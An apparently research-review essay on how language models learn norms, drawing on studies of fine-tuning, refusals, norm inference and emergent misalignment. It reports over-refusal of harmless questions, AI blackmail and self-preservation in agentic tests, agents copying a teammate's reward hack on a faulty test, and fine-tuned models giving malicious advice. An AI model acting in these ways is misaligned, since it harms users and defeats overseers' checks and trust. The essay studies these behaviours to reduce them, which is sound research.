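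The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on a broader automated assessment. Training on near-copies of the tests improved results on those tests but not on the broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Likewise, a developer who taught the privacy norm with a thousand examples about landlords could get an excellent score on landlord cases and learn little about how the model would handle the marketing team case.

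### Were the reasons what helped?

These results fit the idea that reasons teach a model more than actions do, but they don't isolate the effect of reasons. Anthropic describes the better responses as rewritten to include deliberation, but Kutasov and colleagues' fuller account shows that the model wrote new responses under an instruction that also favored openness, rule-following and deference to people. Those responses could have differed from the originals in tone, what the assistant did next, and how strongly they expressed the values the tests measure. A cleaner experiment would keep every action the same and change only the reason, perhaps replacing it with an equally long passage about costs or company procedure.

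The advice data had a similar complication. Claude drafted and revised a user's question, and was instructed to follow its constitution when answering. It then compared the answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Misconduct rose to 19% when this final rewrite was left out, but only to 2%, which is within the margin of error, when the revision of the questions was left out.

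That result is nearly as bad as no training, yet the unrewritten answers also gave advice about ethical problems, and most of them presumably included reasons. So giving reasons was probably not enough. The rewritten answers may have had better reasons or better advice. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the quality of the responses matters, and their experiment supports this more directly than it supports the claim that a model must learn the reasons for a norm.

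Another of their changes helped without adding any reasons. They took chat exercises for reinforcement learning and added tools and more varied background instructions, keeping the users' requests the same. The tools were never useful for the task, but models trained with these exercises still improved somewhat faster on the blackmail tests and similar tests. The tests may have looked less foreign to models already familiar with tools, much as the Sokoban models learned to read the names of the moves when trained on varied prompts.

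Anthropic reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test. We can't attribute this to explanations alone either, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the test and later models received several new kinds of training at once.

### Refusals without the apology

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, came closer to separating a reason from the rest of a response. They took 256 responses refusing harmful requests from a dataset built by Federico Bianchi and colleagues. Most begin with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that" and then explain what is wrong with the request. They made versions with only the refusal, only the explanation, or both, changing the wording as little as possible. They then fine-tuned several pretrained models on each version mixed with 1,024 ordinary demonstrations.

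The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of figures gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered properly, counting partial refusals as failures. The last column shows how often the model complied with harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct test.

| Refusals in the training data | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
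| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |

Training on reasons alone greatly reduced false refusals. Asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on reasons gave instructions, while the one trained on both reasons and a stock refusal apologized and warned about possible harm. The pattern was similar in three other models. Safety fell slightly, by an amount that is hard to measure precisely. Without the stock refusal, compliance with harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, or from 0% to 2% when a different model judged the responses. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama complied 2% of the time with or without the stock refusal.

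But the first two rows show that adding a reason to a stock refusal did not help. Llama answered fewer harmless questions after training on the refusal with a reason than after training on the refusal alone, and so did two of the other three models. If including a reason were enough to teach the norm, training on both should have worked better.

The order in which a model writes offers a likely explanation. It produces a response one token at a time, and each token depends only on the request and the tokens before it:

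P(response | request) = P(w₁ | request) × P(w₂ | request, w₁) × P(w₃ | request, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁ is the first token of the response. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I'm sorry", the model has to start refusing or complying before it writes any of the reason. It can learn to refuse based on a word in the request, such as "kill", and the reason that follows will only justify the refusal. When a response opens with "Counterfeiting money is illegal", its first words already depend on what the person wants to do.

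When Kim and Kim put the fixed opening "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions, even though the opening wasn't a refusal. They suggest that a model can come to associate any repeated opening with refusing.

They also added the stock refusal only to responses about requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as shooting a photo, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. It answered most questions with the other words as before. Answer rates fell similarly for "kill", "drug" and "steal". The result for "money" is less clear, because the model answered fewer questions about money whichever word the refusals were paired with.

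The benefit of reasons depends on their content, and their length doesn't explain it. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, making it about as long as a stock refusal, models still answered many more harmless questions than after training on refusals alone. Llama answered 80% of the harmless questions when trained on reasons that named the requested action, and 66% when the reasons used phrases like "this kind of behavior". Naming the action may help a model connect the refusal to what makes the request harmful.

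For the privacy norm, this suggests that the assistant should vary the opening sentence of its refusals, and that its reason should mention who is asking and what the information was for. "I can't discuss medical information" is also a reason, but for the surface rule.

### Reading the reasons before seeing the examples

Developers can also give reasons in documents that a model reads before it sees any demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories describe the characters' motives as well as their actions. None of these texts was specifically about blackmail, but training on them lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

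Models learned the content of the constitution better from the documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers worried that a model might memorize the text without acting on it, as a child may repeat a lesson without applying it. But models that recalled the constitution more accurately also blackmailed less. This is only weak evidence that understanding reduced the blackmail, because models trained on more documents tended to do better on both measures. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

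The cheese experiment described earlier, in which two models drew different values from identical transcripts, shows more clearly what such documents can do. Li and colleagues call this use of documents model spec midtraining. Bayes' rule gives a simple way to think about it. For two candidate values, A (affordability) and B (a liking for American things), and the cheese transcripts D,

p(A | D) / p(B | D) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [p(D | A) / p(D | B)]

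If both values predict the transcripts equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the transcripts are not evidence for one value over the other. The outcome then depends on p(A) / p(B), which the documents had already changed. The formula shows why more cheese transcripts would not have helped, although fine-tuning isn't literally Bayesian inference.

Li and colleagues tested the documents without the cheese transcripts. They trained some models on the documents, which said the model should like affordable things, and then gave them general instruction training. These models generalized less well than models trained on both the documents and the transcripts. The transcripts evidently helped the model act on the value, although they did not identify it.

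The method also worked in a more realistic setting. Li and colleagues wrote a guide about self-preservation for two larger models. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Li and colleagues trained the models on documents about the guide, then on short conversations that followed it, and then gave them the email-agent test described earlier.

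| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents and the demonstrations each did much worse alone than together. Models given the documents along with demonstrations that contained no reasoning also did better than models given only demonstrations with reasoning.

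Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5 trained with the documents needed about one-fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result. This comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents, so the reduction in total training is smaller. With Qwen3, the advantage disappeared at the largest amounts of data, where demonstrations with reasoning also brought misconduct close to zero and the test became too easy to separate the methods. Training on explanations first may help most when a developer has few examples, or it may keep an advantage that only a harder test would show.

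### Explaining a rule or adding more rules

Explaining a rule also adds detail, and the detail alone might help. Li and colleagues tested this by writing three guides with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many narrower rules. The second and third guides were equally long, and all the models trained on the same amount of text.

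Both longer guides reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules, so some of the benefit of explaining a norm may come from saying more about what it requires, which a long list of cases can also do. The explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting their own rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time after the bare rules, 12% after the narrower rules and 2% after the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. We would expect this if knowing a rule's purpose makes it harder to misread, though the differences for Qwen3 are small.

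A later experiment found much less benefit from explanations. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules about honesty, avoiding harm and being pro-American. One gave no reason for the rules. Another said the model must follow them because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four from the pro-American rule; for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

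The models learned these reasons well enough to cite them when explaining their choices. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking their rules, either by answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics or, for two of the models, by cheating on programming tasks. The reason in a model's constitution made little difference to how the model behaved afterwards.

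This result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' findings, because their models weren't later trained in a way that rewarded misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

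The reason Khursheed and colleagues gave for avoiding harm is also poor. It appeals to America's reputation rather than to the person who gets hurt, so a model that followed it would have no reason to avoid harm that nobody discovers. Their experiment shows that merely attaching a reason to a rule gives little protection against rewards that conflict with it. Whether a better reason would give more protection is still an open question.

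### When the model has to find the reason itself

In all these experiments, the developers or another model supplied good reasons, whereas the children in Walker and Lombrozo's study had to come up with their own. The children's explanations were mostly poor, but they still benefited. So even if reasons help both children and models, they may help in different ways. A model that learns to write better reasons has learned from the content of the reasons it was given, but a child who only talked about the plot must have benefited from something else.

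Asking a model to reason before it answers is closer to what the children did, but it doesn't reliably help. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the values expressed in their responses. The gap was slightly larger when the models reasoned first (0.1785, compared with 0.1685, on the paper's distance measure). This comparison also concerns how a model applies what it has already learned, whereas explaining changed what the children took from the story.

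A better comparison would have the model write its own explanation during training. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), for example, a model states rules for its own behavior, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the two agree. Training can change the rules, the behavior or both. The training favors precise rules, because judges may disagree about whether a response follows a vague rule such as aiming to be "a good and respectful model".

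After the models were trained on 756 examples from eight categories, their stated rules and behavior also agreed better in two categories that the researchers had left out. This suggests that models can learn a general habit of doing what they say they do. Unlike the children, however, the models were rewarded for consistency. A consistent model can also have the wrong rule. For example, an assistant might state "I never discuss medical information" and then refuse to give a patient their own test result.

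## Can models infer an unfamiliar norm by watching others?

A new receptionist who thought medical information was off limits would probably drop the idea after a morning of watching patients at the clinic collect their own results. Children pick up many local norms this way, and three-year-olds can infer one from a single action. But people do many things that no norm requires, so an observer also has to work out which actions reflect a norm.

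Children often copy an adult's pointless actions, such as tapping a box before opening it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, cite evidence that children do this because they take the odd action for a norm. But children are also selective. In a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying meant a material loss.

### A café with a hidden norm

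*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can learn a norm by watching others. The agent enters a café laid out as a grid, where five to nine other characters are going about their business. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and on each turn it moves one square or waits. The café has a hidden norm. Characters can break it, but a red X that everyone can see then marks the offender for one turn.

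The researchers wrote 50 norms and made them arbitrary, so that a model could not know them from pretraining.

| Type of norm | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Characters may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right door |

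The newcomer knows how its actions will score:

reward = 10 × goals reached − 0.1 × turns − 5 × collisions − 20 × violations

A single violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals.

The newcomer first spent 200 turns in the café. After each turn, the model wrote down what it thought the norm was. At least one other character ignored the norm, so the newcomer could see violations. Li and colleagues then froze the model's final belief and tested it in new episodes, half in the café and half in a layout it had not seen, such as a library. They designed each test so that the shortest route would break the norm. The table shows how often the newcomer reached both goals without a violation.

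| Newcomer | Café | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Most of the difficulty is in discovering the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the norm. The small drop in new layouts suggests that what the better models did learn was not tied to the café.

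The human figure shows only that people can learn these norms in the time available. Fifty adults tried two norms each, about four people per norm, and the figure uses the best performer on each norm. An average adult would do worse, perhaps much worse. No children took part.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then leveled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and getting penalized for it. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own violations.

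In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 turns that characters must not move within six squares of someone from another group. During that time, other characters made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model revised this belief only when it received a penalty itself.

One of those moves should have been enough to rule out the belief, because the move would certainly have earned a red X if the belief were true. Compliance can also be informative when no single action settles the matter. Suppose that characters would use three doors equally often if there were no rule, and the next 12 all avoid the left one. The probability of that happening by chance is (2/3)¹², or about 0.008, which favors a ban on the left door over no rule about doors by about 130 to 1. The learner in the ribbon example similarly drew a conclusion from the absence of Hibbles.

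The test's design may have exaggerated the difference between the sources of evidence. The prompt described a model's own penalties in words, but other characters' penalties appeared as marks in the picture, so a model that reads pictures poorly could have missed them. A version that reported everyone's penalties in words would show how much this matters. Models also kept a full record of only the last ten turns, but this can't explain the 173 moves, because those turns always held about 30 counterexamples, roughly three per turn.

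Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing skill by using reinforcement learning on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that had scored zero. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Each trained version learned from one type of norm and was tested on new norms of the same type. The best training combined choosing permitted actions with judging whether someone else's move broke the norm, and it raised success to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 test episodes.

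The models did learn the exercises they trained on. Those that practiced only judging moves improved from 53% to 80% accuracy on unfamiliar norms, where guessing would give 50%, but they still never succeeded in the café. After every kind of training, models' beliefs barely changed when they watched others. These results are discouraging, but they come from one small model, and a larger one might learn more from the same exercises.

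Fine-tuning has worked better for norms a model could have read about. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to state the cultural norm behind a scene in which someone follows it, breaks it or has yet to act. When another model used these statements as guidance, 77% of its responses reflected the expected norm, compared with 73% when the guidance came from the first model before fine-tuning.

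### Telling a norm from a habit

A newcomer could pass some of the café tests by copying whatever the others do. To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was doing this, Li and colleagues took eight norms it had handled perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit, such as pausing after every step. Lacking the habit carried no penalty. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. In one case, though, it took the pauses as a sign of queueing rules and missed the real norm, which was about a door.

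That is decent evidence against simple copying, at least for norms that are easy for the model. But models also inferred norms that didn't exist. Inventions made up 43% of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs. For one norm, it correctly inferred the shape of the queue but added an exit route and areas to keep clear, which weren't part of the norm.

Wynn and colleagues found much more copying. Their newcomer was a small model answering hard exam questions. Two other models showed it their reasoning only if its message followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. Otherwise they replied "No response." An editor model studied past conversations and edited the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. The two other models also had quirks that nobody enforced. Editors that followed the norm better also copied more of these quirks.

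Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it does no harm, so the researchers made it harmful by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the background models wasteful quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The editors knew about the limit, but most kept copying, and the newcomer did worse on both the exam questions and the norm. With the strongest editor, Gemma 4 31B, both scores fell by more than half.

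Preschoolers copied less when copying had a downside, so children and models appear to respond differently to the same feature of a situation. The comparison is loose, however, because the tasks have little in common and Wynn and colleagues tested no children. Their simplest editor also had instructions to make each message consistent with the conversations it had seen, which is close to an instruction to copy.

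### When agents copy a teammate's cheat

Another experiment seems to show that models pick up behavior from each other very easily. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code written to fit a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the faulty test's expected answer.

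When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' programs, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected" according to whether it had passed the tests. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions included an extra sentence saying that programs that pass the tests are accepted, and 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained, and one accepted cheat still raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The effect was smaller in some other OpenAI models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

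Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission, which would be a kind of norm inference. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance and penalizing the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning.

But 68% is a high rate of copying for a cheat that the team has just punished. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Imitation explains this more easily than learning a norm does, because every honest program fails the faulty test and the record contains a cheating program that passes.

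Imitation can't be the whole explanation either. Some agents worked alone with no record and nothing to copy, but with the sentence about acceptance in their instructions. They cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence told them what would count as success. A simple model of their choice is that an agent cheats if

P(accepted | cheat) × V − C > P(accepted | honest) × V

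Here V is how strongly the agent wants to get its work accepted, and C is the importance it gives to the rule against cheating. No one rewarded these agents or changed their weights during the experiment, so V must come from earlier training. The sentence about acceptance raises the probability on the left, and seeing honest teammates fail lowers the probability on the right. In a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail was enough by itself to raise cheating from 0% to 14%.

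An "accepted" label can change both sides of the comparison, because it makes acceptance look more likely and may also reduce C by suggesting that the team doesn't mind. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that older research on artificial agents treated sanctions as changes in payoffs, which made sense because the researchers had designed the agents' decision-making. Researchers may not know how a language model makes decisions. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) adds that social norms depend on shared expectations, which behavior alone does not reveal.

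Seeing an accepted cheat gives agents a method to copy and a reason to expect a reward for using it. This seems to explain most of these results without assuming that the agents inferred a norm. Researchers could test this by leaving the accepted cheat in the record but telling agents that hidden tests will decide their own grade. Agents that cheat to get their work accepted should then stop, while agents that think the team allows cheating might continue.

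The effect also carried over to new problems. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so if any agents wrote down what their team permitted, it had little effect.

### Why watching mattered in one study and not the other

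NormGym's newcomers learned little from watching, while Vaid's agents needed only one example, but the two groups had different things to learn. Vaid's agents saw a teammate's cheat, which was a working program with a label. The café norms in NormGym were never written down, and finding one could require tracking several characters over many turns.

The lessons also differed in whether they helped the agent reach its goal. Copying the cheat got an agent past a test it could not pass honestly, whereas learning a café norm meant giving up the shortest route. Models may adopt a useful method from others more quickly than a restriction, though neither study tested this directly.

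The researchers also measured different things. Li and colleagues tested whether a model's stated belief became more accurate, while Vaid counted cases of cheating. An agent can copy a program without forming a belief about what its team allows, so the 94% figure is not evidence that models are good at learning norms by watching.

### Finding the rule behind labeled examples

The newcomers in the café had to infer the norm while pursuing goals and avoiding collisions, but inference is easier to study when the learner has nothing else to do. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman gave models a task that people had already done. People saw small sets of colored shapes and had to work out which ones were "wudsy", with feedback after each set. The models received the same shapes described in words. One of 112 rules defined "wudsy" each time. Some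 rules concerned only the object itself ("blue or small"), while others depended on the rest of the set ("the only blue object").

| Accuracy near the end of learning | Rules about the object alone | Rules involving other objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |

These are old models, and they already performed about as well as people. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 to state the rule, its final answer never involved a relation to other objects. When the rule was "the only blue object", GPT-4 proposed "small blue rectangle or triangle", which happened to fit 82% of the labels. It had combined attributes of earlier examples into a surface rule. People may do the same, but no one has reliable data on the rules they used.

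Accuracy is also weak evidence that a model learns as people do. A copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the correct labels reached 93% accuracy but explained only 58% of the variation in people's answers, while a copy fine-tuned on people's responses explained 85%. But fine-tuning on people's responses made almost no difference on two rules that used a new concept, whether a shape had the majority or minority color.

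### Models and children on analogies

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave the same puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine and four models. For example, if "a b" changes to "a c", how should "g h" change? The researchers then gave them the same kinds of puzzle with Greek letters and with an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, which everyone could see in order.

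| Correct answers | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the models started level with or ahead of the children, and all four fell behind with symbols. Claude 3.5 could say which symbol came before or after another about as well as it could with letters, so unfamiliarity with the order doesn't explain its decline. However, the models had at most ten tokens for each answer, which left no room to work anything out. *KiVA* (2024) tested models of that period, including OpenAI's o1, on visual puzzles based on experiments with children, and likewise reports that the models could not solve them as people do.

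Models have also had trouble recognizing analogies between stories. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that models did as well as people when analogous stories looked alike, but often did worse than chance when they didn't. The third graders had the same trouble with Kim's story.

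Newer models do much better on at least one task from child research. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) adapted the kind of test that taught children what a "jiggy" was. A model saw two rows of shapes with the same invented name and the same pattern, such as small–large–small. It then chose between new shapes in that pattern and familiar shapes in a different one. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. GPT-5.4-mini did so only 32% of the time when it answered directly, but 83% when it reasoned step by step. This suggests that the ten-token limit may have hurt the older models.

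The result depends on the relation. When the rows matched by number instead, GPT-5.4 scored 82.5%. Minegishi and colleagues also found that early layers in open models grouped the pictures by object, while later layers grouped them by pattern. Changing the activity of particular attention heads shifted the model's preference toward one answer or the other.

Larger models generally chose the pattern more often, and the researchers compare this to the relational shift in children. The similarity is only in the results, because a larger model is a separate learner, not a smaller model that has grown older. The models also always saw at least two examples together, so finding out whether comparison helps them as it helped the three-year-olds would require a test with a single example.

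## Do demonstrations teach a new norm or select one the model already has?

A model that passed such a test might have known the pattern beforehand, and the same doubt applies to the fine-tuning experiments. Pretraining text describes many kinds of characters, including doctors who keep confidences and people who gossip. When a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse the caller and the employer, the model may only learn which of these familiar characters to imitate, without abstracting anything from the two cases. This possibility is the strongest objection to comparing fine-tuning with the way children learn relational schemas.

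### Fine-tuning as choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a full statement of the idea behind the objection. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that request. The strictest version of this view treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating about the character c, given a request x and a response y:

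p(c | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, c) × p(c)

A discreet receptionist would refuse the caller, so the demonstration makes the model more likely to respond as that character. The model then answers the landlord as the receptionist would. It could pass all four privacy tests even if the demonstrations taught it nothing new about privacy.

Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this view is somewhat too strong. They cite mixed evidence on whether later training teaches models anything new. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in pretraining. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

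One reply is that children also bring prior knowledge. Three-year-olds did much better at the hiding game once they could think of the objects as Daddy, Mommy and Baby, a relation they already knew. In Nichols's account of moral learning, children already have candidate rules in mind and only need to choose among them. If choosing among known rules isn't learning a norm, then children in some of these experiments weren't learning norms either. So the objection does little to weaken a comparison with Nichols's account. It is a much bigger problem for a comparison with structural alignment, in which the learner ends up with a schema it didn't have before.

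The reply has limits, because the two kinds of prior knowledge differ. The three-year-olds knew about families but had never played the game, whereas a pretrained model has probably read the privacy norm itself many times, along with arguments about its exceptions. Developmental psychologists invent words and arrangements so that children can't rely on what they already know. Most of the fine-tuning experiments on norms instead used familiar norms, such as those against blackmail and against helping with violence.

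### A norm nobody has written down

An arbitrary norm absent from pretraining would help to separate selection from abstraction. Suppose an employee may forward a message only to someone who joined the company after the message's author did. This norm is relational because who may receive a message depends on who wrote it. The nearest familiar norm is probably about rank, so the demonstrations should include newly hired directors and long-serving clerks, so that rank can't explain who may receive a message.

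A model that can only select a norm it already has should fail on new companies, even if it memorizes the demonstrations. One that can abstract a rule from the demonstrations should succeed, and should do better when they are more varied. The rule would be new to the model, though built from familiar ideas such as joining and coming later.

NormGym's norms were arbitrary in this way, but its newcomers had to discover them by watching. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) controlled a model's prior knowledge more tightly by pretraining a small model from scratch on sequences of artificial symbols. Each task had two possible answer rules, such as giving the last step of a sequence or the first. They trained the model to use one rule everywhere, then fine-tuned it to use the other for a single task in a single domain (a set of related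 sequences), and measured how far the second rule spread to other domains.

On the hardest task, raising the second rule's share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled its spread, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Earlier exposure to a rule can therefore make narrow training generalize more widely, at least when the task is hard for the model. But even 32.5% is a lot of exposure, so this comparison can't show what happens with a rule that was absent from the pretraining data.

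### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for selection comes from models that generalized far beyond their examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

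*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up only 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The broad misconduct largely disappeared when the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

The code is insecure in both datasets, but they differ in the relation between what the user wanted and what the assistant supplied. The model seems to have responded to that relation rather than to a property of the code alone, although it had presumably learned about deception and sabotage long before.

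In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

They then looked for features of the model's internal activity that had become stronger. One, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, as Marks and colleagues point out, so the training apparently strengthened something the model already had.

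*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Nadaf tested more directly whether the structure exists before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity was similar across four unrelated topics. Removing this shared component throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared component to the original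 model produced misconduct in up to 45.4% of answers.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses an existing structure, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it may have blocked learning in general and not just generalization. Nadaf's model had already been instruction-tuned, so the structure may not come from pretraining. In this model, the educational version of the insecure code also led to slightly more misconduct than the insecure code itself, so Betley's control result may not hold for every model.

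### Why the examples did not narrow the lesson

Emergent misalignment is surprising if models follow the size principle. The 6,000 examples of insecure code should overwhelmingly favor "harm users who ask for code" over "harm users", just as 200 medical refusals in a row would favor a norm limited to medical information. A model that reasoned this way should have written insecure code but treated users well otherwise.

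One way out is that fine-tuning may not treat the requests as evidence. The probability of a whole example under a hypothesis h has two parts:

p(x, y | h) = p(x | h) × p(y | x, h)

The size principle penalizes the broad rule through p(x | h), the probability of getting this request under rule h. But developers often calculate the training error only on the assistant's words, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Then only p(y | x, h), the probability of the response given the request and the rule, counts, so the penalty disappears. Similarly, when the island adult decides in advance to inspect four Glerks, that choice is no evidence about whether the rule covers Hibbles.

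A character who sabotages code but otherwise behaves well would answer every programming request the same way as one who sabotages code and also does harm elsewhere, so the 6,000 examples favor neither. The outcome depends on which character the model assigned a higher probability before training on them. People who secretly sabotage code but are kind in every other way are presumably rare in pretraining text, so the prior favors the character who also does harm elsewhere.

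The same reasoning explains the educational version. A helpful teacher would supply flawed code for a security course, so the response is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues describe a related technique, inoculation prompting, in which the developer changes the training request to ask explicitly for insecure code. By analogy, they say, praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act rather than to bully. They cite no study of children.

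Explanations based on priors are easy to fit after the fact, and this one doesn't account for all the results. If the prior strongly favored the broad trait, GPT-4o should have misbehaved most of the time after training on 6,000 examples, but it gave acceptable answers to most unrelated questions. Broad misconduct might also be easier to learn than narrow misconduct for reasons unrelated to characters in text. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that training produces broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task.

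The ribbon experiment suggested that people's priors can also favor broad rules. But its participants extended one rule to more people, whereas the models generalized from one kind of wrong behavior to many.

By the same argument, if training ignores how the requests came about, the medical refusals in the privacy demonstrations no longer count against the general norm. They are consistent with an assistant that is discreet about everything and with one that is discreet only about medicine. A model whose prior favors general discretion could then handle the landlord case correctly after training only on medical cases.

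### Is there a single bad character?

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further from the training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Distance made no such difference when they merely instructed a model to be evil. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil character, since that character should appear wherever a question allows it.

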